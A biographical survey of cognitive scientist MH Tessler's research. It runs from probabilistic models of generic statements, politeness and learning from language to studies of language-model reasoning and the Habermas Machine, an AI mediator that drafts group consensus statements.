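# Michael Henry Tessler: from computational cognitive science to Google DeepMind

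## Stanford, to 2018: a mathematical account of general statements

Michael Henry (MH) Tessler is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind in London, where he works on the safety and alignment of large language models, according to his Knight First Amendment Institute profile, *MH Tessler*. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, which enables it to write and answer questions in ordinary language. Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. One common method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data for a particular task. Tessler came to this work from psychology. His website lists a PhD at Stanford, where he worked with Noah Goodman, and a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT with Josh Tenenbaum and Roger Levy. In those years he worked in computational cognitive science, which studies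 the mind by modeling it in computer programs and testing the models' predictions on people. He is best known as first author of the 2024 *Science* paper on the Habermas Machine, an AI system that mediates between people who disagree.

Before Stanford, Tessler was a research assistant to Alex Martin at the US National Institute of Mental Health, starting in 2010 according to a user-edited database (Neurotree's *Michael Henry Tessler*). He and Martin co-authored two brain-imaging papers, from 2015 and 2017.

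Goodman supervised the doctorate, and Michael C. Frank and Ellen Markman sat on the committee. Goodman and Tessler have continued to write together, on learning from language and on predicting people's judgements from descriptions of their values. The dissertation, *Communicating generalizations* (2018), is about generics, which are general statements about a kind with no stated quantity, such as "Robins lay eggs". Tessler set out to give the first formal account of generics that makes numerical predictions about how people understand them.

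Generic sentences are very hard to analyse, although small children use them with ease. "Robins lay eggs" sounds true and "Robins are female" sounds odd, even though each holds of about half of robins, since only the females lay. "Mosquitos carry malaria" sounds true although very few mosquitos do. If all nine justices of the US Supreme Court happened to have even social security numbers, "Supreme Court Justices have even social security numbers" would still strike most people as false. No single percentage for prevalence, the share of a kind that has a given property, can therefore separate the true generics from the rest. Some theorists concluded that generics are not about prevalence at all.

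### Speakers and listeners who model each other

Tessler approached the puzzle with the Rational Speech Act model, which uses probability to describe how speakers and listeners reason about each other to settle what an utterance means. Frank and Goodman had published its basic form in 2012. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has to pick out one of them with a single word, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

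The calculation starts from a literal listener, an imaginary hearer who knows what the words mean and reasons no further:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \cdot [[u]](s)$$

Here *s* is a possible state of the world (which object the speaker means), *u* is the utterance, and $u(s)$ is 1 if the utterance is true of that state and 0 if it is false. On hearing "blue", this listener gives each blue object a probability of one half.

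The speaker chooses words by their effect on the literal listener:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

*C(u)* is the cost of the utterance, for instance its length, and α sets how strongly the speaker favors the best option. With equal costs and α = 1, the speaker picks each word in proportion to the chance that the literal listener will choose the right object after hearing it. For the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, so the speaker chooses "circle" with probability two thirds and "blue" with probability one third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so the speaker chooses each with probability one half.

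Last comes a pragmatic listener, who works backwards from the speaker:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \cdot P_{S_1}(u \mid s)$$

When this listener hears "blue", it compares one half for the square with one third for the circle, and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the square and 0.4 to the circle. The word is equally true of both, and the listener favours the square only because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

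### An uncertain threshold

Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, applied this machinery to generics. The work draws on the dissertation, and *Psychological Review* published the final version in 2019. They kept the idea that generics are about prevalence and gave up the idea that the cut-off is fixed. "Most dogs bark" is true if more than 50% of dogs bark. "Dogs bark", on their account, is true if the prevalence of barking exceeds some threshold, and the language leaves that threshold open, much as it leaves open how many centimetres make a person "tall". The listener has to work with the uncertainty:

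$$L(p, \theta \mid u) \propto P(p)\; P(\theta)\; [\,p > \theta\,]$$

In this equation, *p* is the prevalence and θ the threshold. The term in square brackets is 1 when the prevalence exceeds the threshold, which makes the generic true, and 0 otherwise. *P(θ)* is uniform, so every threshold is equally likely. *P(p)* is the prevalence prior, which is what the listener believes, before hearing anything, about how common the property is in an unfamiliar kind. For egg-laying, one can picture it as a histogram of all the animal kinds the listener knows, sorted by the share of each that lays eggs.

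To explain why people call a generic true or false, Tessler and Goodman treat the verdict as a speaker's choice. The speaker knows the prevalence *p* and either utters the generic or stays silent, and silence is compatible with anything:

$$S(u \mid p) \propto L(p \mid u)^{\lambda}, \quad \text{where } L(p \mid u) = \int L(p, \theta \mid u)\, d\theta$$

The integral averages over the unknown threshold, and λ plays the part that α played above.

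Because the threshold is uniform, a generic about a property with prevalence *p* is true for a share *p* of the possible thresholds, so the listener's new belief is $L(p \mid u) \propto p \cdot P(p)$. Dividing by the prior average of *p* turns this into a probability. Silence leaves the prior unchanged. The speaker's odds of choosing the generic over silence are therefore the ratio of the prevalence to its prior average, raised to the power λ.

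To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of animal kinds contain no egg-layers and that half the animals in each of the other kinds lay eggs. The average prevalence across kinds is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the ratio for robins is 0.5/0.15, or about 3.3. A listener who hears "Robins lay eggs" learns that robins are not among the kinds without egg-layers. Now suppose that every kind is half female. The average is 0.5, the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and a listener who hears "Robins are female" learns nothing. With λ at 2.47, the value that Tessler and Goodman later estimated from data on generics, the speaker endorses "Robins lay eggs" with a probability of about 0.95. The probability for "Robins are female" is 0.5 whatever the value of λ. According to the theory, that sentence is odd because it is uninformative; people in earlier studies had rated it as neither true nor false.

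Linglib, a library that restates linguistic theories as formal proofs, derives the same condition for the model, that a speaker prefers the generic to silence exactly when the prevalence exceeds its prior average. It also lists the predictions from the original simulations, which used smoother priors than the two-spike one above. They give 0.95 for robins laying eggs, 0.50 for robins being female and 0.97 for mosquitos carrying malaria. The mosquito figure is high because in most kinds almost no animal carries malaria, so even a small share stands out. "Sharks don't eat people" gets only 0.41, although it is true of the great majority of sharks. Almost no animals eat people, so a listener would take the sentence to mean that no shark ever does.

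The example of the justices requires one more assumption. In this theory, prevalence is an expectation about the next instance, which need not match a count of past ones. Nobody thinks that even numbers help a lawyer onto the Supreme Court, so the chance that the next justice has one is about 50%, as in any other profession, and the sentence is as uninformative as "Robins are female".

The generics model is simpler than the full scheme in that its literal listener reasons about the threshold, whereas in related models of words like "tall" the pragmatic listener does. Scontras and colleagues say that which approach is right is an open empirical question.

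### Three case studies

Tessler and Goodman tested the theory on Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For generics, they asked 100 people to agree or disagree with thirty sentences about animals, chosen to range from plainly true to plainly false. The answers formed a continuum, which is a difficulty for any theory that sorts generics into true and false. A separate group of 57 people supplied the priors by filling in tables of animals and properties, estimating what percentage of each animal had each property.

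The second study was about habits. "John runs" generalizes over John's runs roughly as "Dogs bark" generalizes over dogs, but with a rate in place of a percentage. Forty people estimated how many men and women had ever done each of 31 things, from wearing socks to stealing cars, and how often those who had done them did so. Then 150 others read statements such as "In the past month, Bill smoked cigarettes 3 times" and judged whether Bill smokes cigarettes. People accepted that someone who climbed mountains three times in a year "climbs mountains". They were less willing to say that someone who hiked three times "hikes", and they did not accept that someone who ran three times in a year "runs".

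Both studies compared the uncertain threshold with simpler accounts. The table gives r², the share of the variation in people's answers that each account explains. Distinctiveness is how strongly the property indicates the kind or, for habits, how few people have ever done the action.

| Account | Generics (30 sentences) | Habits (93 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence or frequency alone | 0.51 | 0.33 |
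| The same, plus distinctiveness | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Fixed threshold, with priors and a speaker | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Uncertain threshold, with priors and a speaker | 0.998 | 0.89 |

The fixed-threshold model is the most important comparison because it differs from the full theory only in having one cut-off for all sentences, plus an allowance for random guessing. It does well on generics, explaining 93% of the variation with a best cut-off of 34%, but it can predict only three outcomes: true, false and neither. It predicts the same rating, 0.90, for "Tigers eat people" and "Peacocks have beautiful feathers", which people rated 0.69 and 0.99. It does poorly on habits. People accept "writes novels" for someone who has written three novels in five years, so the best single cut-off falls below every frequency in the experiment. The model then treats every sentence as literally true and cannot distinguish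 three times a week from three times a year.

Because the analysis estimated people's beliefs about prevalence together with their verdicts, it could in principle have reached its fit of 0.998 by distorting the beliefs, for example by estimating that participants think all mosquitos carry malaria. Tessler and Goodman checked for this and found that the estimated beliefs almost exactly matched those based on the prevalence ratings alone. Some participants wrote that 100% of robins lay eggs, presumably with only the females in mind, so not everyone shared the puzzle's assumption that half of robins do. The model still correctly predicts that people accept "Robins lay eggs", because those answers shift both the prior and the figure for robins.

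A follow-up with 270 people tested whether habitual sentences are about the past or the future. Some participants read that Bill had smoked three times in the past month and had quit yesterday. Across all the activities, information like this lowered agreement with the habitual sentence from 0.85 to 0.29. The model explained 93% of the variation when it used people's own predictions for the coming period, but 3% when it used past frequency. This is good support for interpreting prevalence as expectation, the same interpretation that resolved the example of the justices.

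Neither of these studies changed anyone's prior, so something that merely correlated with the priors could have explained the results. The third study, which used causal statements, did change them. Participants played an astronaut-scientist testing herbs that might make alien animals sleepy, or fertilisers that might make alien plants grow tall. They saw results for ten substances in one of four patterns: either all the substances worked or only some did, and those that worked did so either strongly or weakly. A first group of 140 predicted further results, which confirmed that what they had seen shaped their expectations. Another 358 then learned that one more substance had worked in 20 or in 70 cases out of 100, and judged a sentence such as "Herb X makes the animals sleepy". At 20 in 100, at least half accepted the sentence if the other herbs had mostly failed, but very few did if the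 others had nearly always worked. The model explained 84% of the variation, though across only eight data points.

### Leslie's rival view

Sarah-Jane Leslie, the most influential critic of frequency-based theories in psychology, drew the opposite conclusion from the same puzzles. As Tessler and Goodman describe her view, generics express an innate, default way of generalising from instances to a kind, rather than a frequency. If the property is characteristic of the kind, or striking (meaning dangerous), a few instances are enough to make the generic true, provided that the exceptions merely lack the property. "Robins lay eggs" meets this condition because male robins merely fail to lay eggs, whereas "Robins are female" does not, because the males have a rival property, being male. If a property is neither characteristic nor striking, as in "Barns are red", almost every member of the kind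 must have it.

Evidence from both children and adults supports Leslie's view. By some measures, young children handle generics much earlier than "some" and "most". If generics were thresholds like "most" but with a more complicated rule for setting them, one would expect children to find them harder. Adults who have heard "Most spiders shed their skin" tend to remember "Spiders shed their skin", and they rarely make the reverse error.

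Tessler and Goodman answer that an open threshold is easier to learn than a fixed one. To understand generics, a child need only grasp that they concern prevalence and that higher is better, whereas learning "most" also requires discovering the 50% threshold. Tessler and Goodman suggest that danger affects judgments of generics by changing the prevalences people have in mind. Dangerous properties are rare across kinds, which lowers the prior average, and people may also overestimate how common they are in the kind being described. They had only pilot data for this and did not try to separate the two effects.

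The case studies do not test Leslie's theory directly. It makes no numerical predictions, and none of the losing models in the table is hers. But her argument against frequency-based accounts relies heavily on the claim that no threshold could fit the examples, and the data support that claim only for fixed thresholds. Some evidence still favors her side. People accept both "tigers are striped" and "mosquitoes carry malaria", yet they agree that being striped is one aspect of being a tiger and deny that carrying malaria is one aspect of being a mosquito. A theory based only on prevalence can explain why both sentences sound true. To explain the difference between them, it needs an account of the knowledge behind the prior, which Tessler and Goodman left for later work.

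### Politeness

Between 2016 and 2020 Tessler used the same kind of model to study why people so often say less than they know, or something false, to be nice. He worked with Erica Yoon, also at Stanford, and with Goodman and Frank. *Talking with tact* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016), to which Yoon and Tessler contributed equally, gave the speaker two goals, to inform and to be kind. When the goals conflict, the speaker sometimes tells white lies. *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to indirect remarks like the one in its title.

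The fullest version is *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (2020), in which Yoon, Tessler and colleagues added a third goal. Bob has recited a bad poem and asks Ann what she thought. Ann chooses her words *w* to maximise

$$U_{total} = \omega_{inf} U_{inf} + \omega_{soc} U_{soc} + \omega_{pres} U_{pres} - C(w)$$

The first term rewards words that lead Bob to the truth, and the second rewards words that lead him to think well of his poem. The third, self-presentation, rewards words that make Bob believe Ann has a certain mix of motives, such as being both honest and kind. The ω's are weights and *C(w)* is again a cost. The third term needs one more layer of reasoning than the blue-square game, because Ann has to consider how Bob will infer her motives. If she wants to look both honest and kind, "It wasn't terrible" becomes a good choice because it is vague enough to spare Bob's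 feelings but too faint to pass for flattery.

In a preregistered experiment, 202 participants read twelve such scenes, which combined four levels of quality with three instructions about whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. They built the speaker's reply from menus, choosing "It was" or "It wasn't" and then "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". As predicted, negation was most common when the work was bad and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind. The model with all three goals explained 97% of the variation, only slightly more than the 96% explained by a model without the kindness term. But a comparison that penalises extra flexibility favoured the full model by a factor of more than 50,000, and only the full model reproduced the strong preference for calling the worst performances "not terrible" or "not bad".

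The instructions never mentioned self-presentation. Yoon and colleagues inferred its weight from the pattern of replies, and it was the largest of the three weights under every instruction, even when the speaker was supposed to care only about accuracy. The evidence for this goal is therefore that the model can't account for people's choices among the eight possible replies without it. People who can choose their own words could respond in many other ways, such as by praising one metaphor in a poem.

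Zhao's later University of Washington thesis, *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, examined both people and language models, partly through their free replies. Models with 70 billion or more parameters (adjustable numbers) reproduced key effects from the earlier research.

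## MIT and the move to DeepMind, 2018 to 2023: learning from language in people and machines

After his dissertation, Tessler joined MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences as a postdoctoral associate. His two mentors there were Tenenbaum, who treats human learning as probabilistic inference, and Levy, who studies how people process sentences. Tessler moved from his main question at Stanford, when people accept a general statement as true, to what they learn from hearing one. He also asked, more broadly, what people gain by learning from words as well as from their own experience. His speaker's biography on Underline, a site for conference recordings, describes language as a vehicle for transmitting knowledge.

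In March 2019 Tessler gave a talk at MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The department's announcement summarized his hypothesis that hearing "Feps eat berries" about an unfamiliar animal gives a listener the same information as seeing one fep eat berries. People often conclude more from the sentence than a single sighting would justify, which Tessler attributed to their reasoning about the speaker. A US National Science Foundation fellowship then supported his work with Levy on how children understand words like "big", which, like "tall", have no fixed threshold. The wording of a sentence can help listeners work out the threshold. "That Great Dane is big" may lead them to compare the dog with dogs in general, while "That is a big Great Dane" leads them to compare it with other Great Danes.

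Tessler also studied word learning with the psychologist Manuel Bohn. In *How young children integrate information sources to infer the meaning of words* (2021), Bohn, Tessler, Merrick and Frank measured children's sensitivity to three clues: the words they already know, the expectation that speakers try to be informative, and what the speaker and child have already shared. A Rational Speech Act model that combined these clues closely predicted how children, on average, interpreted new words when several clues were present. In *Modeling Individual Differences in Children's Information Integration During Pragmatic Word Learning* (2022), Bohn, Schmidt and colleagues fitted the model to 60 individual children aged three to five, and it correctly predicted their choices in most trials.

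### Ten games and eight generations

People can also build on knowledge that nobody could have acquired alone. In *Growing knowledge culturally across generations to solve novel, complex tasks*, Tessler, Tsividis and colleagues (2021) tested how far written messages can support this. Earlier experiments had shown that instructions help people learn video games faster, but those instructions were correct and complete, whereas someone who has just failed at an unfamiliar game can pass on only fragments.

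The experiment used ten games in the style of early Atari titles, with everything on the screen shown as coloured squares. Players knew that the arrow keys moved them and that the space bar sometimes did something. They had to discover the rest, including which squares were deadly and what counted as winning. In one game they had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. In another, "Avoid George", a yellow square turned green squares purple, and the player won by keeping at least one green for about twenty seconds.

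Eighty people took part, in ten chains of eight. Each person played all ten games, with two lives per game, and after each game wrote a message for the next person in the chain. The text box already contained the message the writer had received, which they could keep, edit or delete. Part of the writer's bonus depended on how well the next player did.

The first players won almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later generation won about 1.5 more levels than the one before, or roughly ten more in total by the eighth. Players also needed about four fewer key presses per level with each generation. In some games, a chain's results varied widely from one player to the next. But when one player could not beat even the first level, the next often did well and sometimes mastered the whole game.

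Tessler and his co-authors compared the chains with people who had played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average lone player in roughly the same number of lives. The areas under the two sets of learning curves had a correlation of 0.87 across games, but this is weaker evidence than the similar number of lives, because a hard game is hard for chains and lone players alike. Handing a game to a stranger every two lives, with only a note as guidance, does not seem to have hindered the chains much.

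The team also examined what the notes contained. Two people agreed on a coding scheme using 200 sentences. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, applied the scheme to the rest, and its accuracy on the hand-labelled sentences was 78.5%. Most sentences were concrete, either describing how the game works ("You die if you touch one of the moving squares") or giving instructions. Early players wrote most of these, while later ones tended to add more general strategy, such as not boxing oneself in. Players who received more concrete statements went further in the game. Message length made no difference once the analysis accounted for the kinds of sentence in the message.

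This last result is a correlation, since better players also wrote more concrete messages. The text box also opened with the previous message already in it, which by itself prevents forgetting, so chains that had to write each message from scratch might have done worse. The experiment did not include chains that learned by watching instead of reading, and Tessler and colleagues accept that language may not be necessary for this kind of progress. A version of the paper won the best paper award at a 2021 workshop on cooperative AI, according to Tessler's website.

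### Combining advice with play

The chains showed that a note can carry useful knowledge, but not how a reader combines the note with what happens on the screen. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) proposed an answer in *Language and Experience*, using a computer model that learns from both. Cédric Colas led the work, and Tessler, by then at DeepMind, helped formulate the research questions and the model's broad design. Colas and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

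The model compares possible sets of rules for a game. Each set, or theory, is a program that the model can run as a game of its own. The probability of a theory depends on three things:

$$P(T \mid E, L) \propto P(E \mid T)\; P(L \mid T)\; P(T)$$

Here *T* is the theory, *E* is the experience of play so far and *L* is the advice. *P(T)* is higher for theories with fewer rules. To estimate *P(E | T)*, the model replays its own moves under the theory 20 times and counts how often the events it observed happen again. *P(L | T)* is the probability that a person who believed the theory would have written that exact advice. To estimate it, Colas and colleagues describe the theory to a language model (Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters), prompt it to advise a future player, and calculate the probability it assigns to the actual advice. This uses the same reasoning as the Rational Speech Act model,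 with a language model as the speaker.

An example with invented numbers shows how the learner combines play and advice. Suppose yellow squares are equally likely to be deadly or harmless, and a player who thought them deadly would be ten times more likely to write "avoid yellow" than one who thought them harmless. After the learner reads that message, the odds are ten to one that yellow is deadly. The learner then touches a yellow square and survives, which happens in one of 20 replays if yellow is deadly and in all 20 if it is harmless. The odds fall to 10 × 1/20, or one to two, so the learner now leans towards thinking yellow is harmless.

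A game with only five kinds of object allows more than 10²⁰ theories, far too many to check. The model therefore keeps 20 theories and revises them one rule at a time, using the language model to suggest rules that fit the advice. It plans its moves with the most probable theory. When choosing what to touch or shoot next, it favours objects that are likely to help it progress and objects on which its 20 theories differ, because it can learn most from those.

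Colas and colleagues tested the model and 120 people on ten games. One group of people played without advice, a second received a message from an earlier human player, and a third received one from the model. Without advice, the median person solved nine of the ten games within ten lives and the model solved all ten. A deep reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error without explicit rules, completed no levels in ten lives. Llama on its own, with prompts to reason and plan, never completed more than one level of any game.

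Human advice cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. The table gives the gains over play alone on a score from 0 to 1 that combines how far players got with how fast they learned.

| Learner | With human advice | With the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| Model | +0.04 | +0.09 |

People did about equally well with either kind of advice, since the difference between 0.12 and 0.15 could easily be chance. The model clearly learned more from model-written advice, which may be partly because it interprets messages with the same language model that wrote them. Human messages also contained analogies ("orange is like terminator") and general tips for approaching the game, which other people can use but the model mostly cannot. Colas and colleagues also had the model write advice based on recordings of human play, and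 other copies of the model still learned more from this than from the players' own messages. They concluded that the difference was in style, not knowledge, though the model may also have worked out more from the recordings than the players had.

Advice changed what players tried. In four of the games, people and models warned about a danger died 37% to 67% less often. Wrong advice did harm in the same way. In "Avoid George", one person and one model were falsely warned that green squares were dangerous. Both avoided green for their first three attempts, while other players touched it about five times over the same attempts. Experience can correct a false belief, as in the yellow square example, but only if the learner risks touching the square. The model cannot judge whether an adviser is reliable.

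Colas and colleagues also repeated the generations experiment with models instead of people, in chains of ten models with two lives each. Performance rose over the generations in eight games, and in the other two, the first model had already mastered the game. In two of the eight, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One of these games can be won in two ways, and a message that described one way steered later players away from the other.

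### A language model with a logical check

The generations study used GPT-3 only to sort sentences, but another paper from Tessler's MIT years was about language models themselves. In *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2021), Maxwell Nye, Tessler, Tenenbaum and Brenden Lake started from the observation that the models of the time wrote fluently but contradicted themselves. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking ("System 1") from slow, logical thinking ("System 2"). Nye and his colleagues regarded language models as having only System 1, and added a small logical program to supply System 2.

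A story might begin, "Daniel went to the garden. Mary traveled to the office. Daniel grabbed the apple." GPT-3 might then propose "Mary dropped the apple there" as the next sentence. A second prompt has GPT-3 translate that sentence into a simple command, drop(Mary, apple). The logical program keeps a record of where everyone is and who is holding what. Mary cannot drop the apple because the record shows that Daniel has it, so the program rejects the sentence and GPT-3 proposes another. The program would accept "Daniel went to the patio."

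When GPT-3 wrote 50 stories of this kind, the program rejected more than half of the sentences, and every story needed at least one replacement. In another test, GPT-3 alone correctly answered 29% of 200 questions about where an object was at the end of a story, and the combined system answered all of them correctly. For these questions, the combined system used GPT-3 only to translate sentences into commands, and the program did all the reasoning, so the perfect score mainly shows that the translations were reliable.

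A harder test used more natural stories about families, a different language model, and rules such as "nobody can be both a person's parent and their uncle." People judged which of two continuations of a story made more sense, and about 80% of the time they chose the one the program had accepted over the one it had rejected. When a second neural network did the checking instead of the logical program, their preference was close to chance. The comparison included only cases in which the program had rejected a continuation, so it does not measure errors that the program missed.

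Nye and colleagues used the same method for instructions such as "walk to the big square". A network predicted both a route and a destination, and the system accepted only routes that ended at the predicted destination. With little training data, this raised accuracy on ordinary test items from 57% to 75%. On instructions that required moving in a direction absent from the training data, accuracy stayed at practically zero, because the check can only select from routes the network proposes. The method is also limited because a person has to write the rules by hand for each new subject. GPT-3 is long out of date, and current models can keep track of an object such as an apple without the added check.

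### DeepMind and the reasoning of language models

The affiliations on Tessler's papers are the best guide to when he moved to DeepMind. One 2021 version of the generations paper lists only MIT. The supplement to a later version, for a workshop held at the end of that year, lists both MIT and DeepMind, as does the 2022 paper by Bohn and colleagues, which gives DeepMind's location as London. He therefore probably joined in the second half of 2021. The budget period of his NSF fellowship ran until February 2022, so the two posts may have overlapped, at least formally.

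His early work at DeepMind included a first model for finding consensus among people with different views, and research on how language models learn and reason. *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022), which Andrew Lampinen led and Tessler co-wrote, extended his MIT research on learning from language to machines. Prompts to language models often include a few solved examples, and the study tested whether adding explanations of the answers helps. Explanations improved performance on a set of 40 difficult tasks, but only in large models. Developers have since trained models to write out their own reasoning before they answer, so users have much less need to supply explanations by hand.

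The second study was about syllogisms, which Tessler had worked on since his first years at Stanford. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, as in "All bakers are artists, and some bakers are chemists, so some artists are chemists." People make many mistakes with syllogisms, and they tend to make the same ones. Tessler had argued, with Goodman in 2014 and with Tenenbaum and Goodman in 2022, that people also draw on probability and treat the premises and conclusion as things someone would say to communicate, so these mistakes are not simply failures of logic.

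*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) examined whether models trained on human writing make the same reasoning mistakes as people. Tiwalayo Eisape, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen led the project, and Tessler helped with its framing and analysis. The team tested four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on all 64 forms of syllogism, using 30 sets of words for each form, and compared the answers with those of 139 people from an earlier experiment. The words in each set had no obvious connection, which matters because people judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. In one classic experiment, described in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

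On the 27 forms that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. In the other 37 forms the correct answer is "nothing follows", and the models almost never gave it. The best model was therefore right on only about a third of all 64 forms, and the finding that the larger models were more logical than people holds only for syllogisms that have a valid conclusion. Eisape and colleagues did find that questioning the models differently could elicit "nothing follows". These results date from 2023, and today's leading models can handle far harder deductions.

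The PaLM 2 models often made the same errors as people. From "No artists are bakers" and "All bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. That is wrong, because any chemists who are not bakers could be artists. The correct conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, but only 3% of people gave that answer. The models also did very badly on this form, and the larger ones did no better. The order in which the premises mention the terms affected the models' answers, as it does people's, even though it has no bearing on the logic. But the larger models usually reasoned correctly on other forms that people find hard.

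To interpret the pattern, Eisape and colleagues compared it with simulations from an established theory, which holds that people imagine a few individuals who fit the premises, draw a conclusion and sometimes look for a counterexample. Larger models gave answers more like those of a simulated reasoner who looks for counterexamples. This remained true when the analysis left out all the correct answers, so the larger models' greater accuracy does not fully explain it. But the comparison assumes that language models reason roughly as the theory describes. Eisape and colleagues name Tessler's 2022 account as an alternative but did not test whether it would fit the models better.

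## DeepMind, 2022 to 2024: an AI mediator for people who disagree

The consensus model that Tessler worked on soon after joining DeepMind led to the Habermas Machine, and much the same team built both. Michiel Bakker, a computer scientist with a PhD from MIT, shared first authorship of the 2022 paper with Martin Chadwick and Hannah Sheahan, and of the 2024 paper with Tessler. Bakker is now an assistant professor at MIT and a senior research scientist at DeepMind, according to MIT Sloan's *Michiel Anton Bakker*. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford psychologist who then also worked at DeepMind, supervised the 2024 project with DeepMind's Matthew Botvinick. Botvinick's second affiliation was University College London in 2022 and Yale Law School in 2024. David Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist, joined the team for the 2024 paper.

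Tessler was fourth author on the 2022 paper, and helped to design the experiments, analyse the data and write the text. He worked on nearly every stage of the 2024 study, and the public plans that the team filed before running its tests are in his name.

In an interview for The Naked Scientists' *AI can help us find common ground* (2024), Summerfield traced the idea to citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of ordinary people deliberates on a political issue, giving reasons and weighing each other's views before deciding. Summerfield said that only so many people fit around a table and only one can talk at a time. The team wondered whether an AI system that took in everyone's views could overcome both limits.

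### A statement that a divided group can accept

Developers often fine-tune language models on people's ratings as though everyone wanted the same thing. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) chose a task where people plainly want different things. Their model had to read several people's opinions on a question, such as whether to renationalise Britain's railways, and write a short group statement meant to express what all of them could accept.

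The team started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote their opinions and then rated the model's drafts from 1 to 7 for both agreement and quality. The team fine-tuned Chinchilla on the drafts with high quality ratings. It did not select for agreement at this stage, because it wanted the model to keep proposing a range of positions.

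The team used the agreement ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person will like a given text. This one takes the question, one person's opinion and one draft as input, so it can give the same draft different scores for different people. The team collected ratings and retrained both models twice.

For a new group, the fine-tuned model writes 16 drafts and the reward model scores each draft for each member. A formula from welfare economics then combines the members' scores:

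$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of people, $u_i$ is the predicted score for person *i*, and α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied people get. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average, the utilitarian choice. At α = 1 it gives the geometric mean, which ranks drafts by the product of the scores. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts, a version called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, who favoured the arrangement that is best for the worst-off person.

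Suppose one draft has predicted scores of 6, 6, 6 and 1, and another has four 4s. The utilitarian rule picks the first draft because its mean score is higher, 4.75 to 4. The other two rules pick the second because the first draft's geometric mean is about 3.8 and its lowest score is 1.

The choice of rule made almost no difference with real groups. Bakker and colleagues had people rate statements selected under each of the three rules, and no rule did reliably better by its own standard. The one clear difference was that the utilitarian rule did more for the least satisfied member than the Rawlsian rule, which is meant to help that member. They attribute these results to utilitarian selection already raising dissenters' ratings, which left the other rules little to add. They used the utilitarian version for their main tests.

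Groups preferred its statements to those of Chinchilla working from a prompt alone in more than 70% of comparisons. Its lead over the fine-tuned model without the selection step was smaller but statistically reliable. Participants also rated each other's opinions, and 65% of the time they rated their favourite machine statement above their favourite opinion from another member. On topics absent from the training data, the figure was about 60%. This was not a hard test, because participants had not written their opinions to win the others over.

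About half of the questions divided the group that discussed them. On 41% of these, every member at least mildly agreed with at least one of the model's statements, an improvement on prompted Chinchilla's already substantial 34%.

A model could also score well by writing bland statements that suit anybody. To check whether this was happening, the team sometimes left one or two members' opinions out of the model's input without telling them. Those members agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less on the seven-point scale than members whose opinions were included, although both rated its quality about equally. The statements therefore depended on what each group had written.

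Testing such systems takes many volunteers. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), with Tessler as fourth author, explored whether language models could stand in for some of them. They used 1,662 sessions of a longer procedure, in which people also criticised the group statement before the system revised it, and fine-tuned models to write each person's criticism from that person's opinion. They defined a good representative as one that leads the group to an equally acceptable result, even if it doesn't use the person's words. Replacing a whole group's criticisms with the fine-tuned models' versions hardly changed the members' approval of the revised statement, though this approval was predicted by a reward model, not reported by people. Jarrett and colleagues intend these agents for simulations, not as substitutes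 for people in real decisions.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used a longer procedure in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. They named their system after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. But its procedure is closer to what mediators call a caucus, in which the mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept. The participants do not talk to one another or read one another's opinions.

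A round on one question lasts about 15 minutes. Each participant first has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A generative model, again a fine-tuned Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, then drafts 16 candidate statements. A personalised reward model with 1.4 billion parameters predicts how each participant would rank them. It learned to do this from earlier participants' rankings, which the team broke down into pairs. For a given person, it assigns each statement a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to fit the rule

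$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}}$$

which gives the probability that the person prefers statement *a* to statement *b*. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance.

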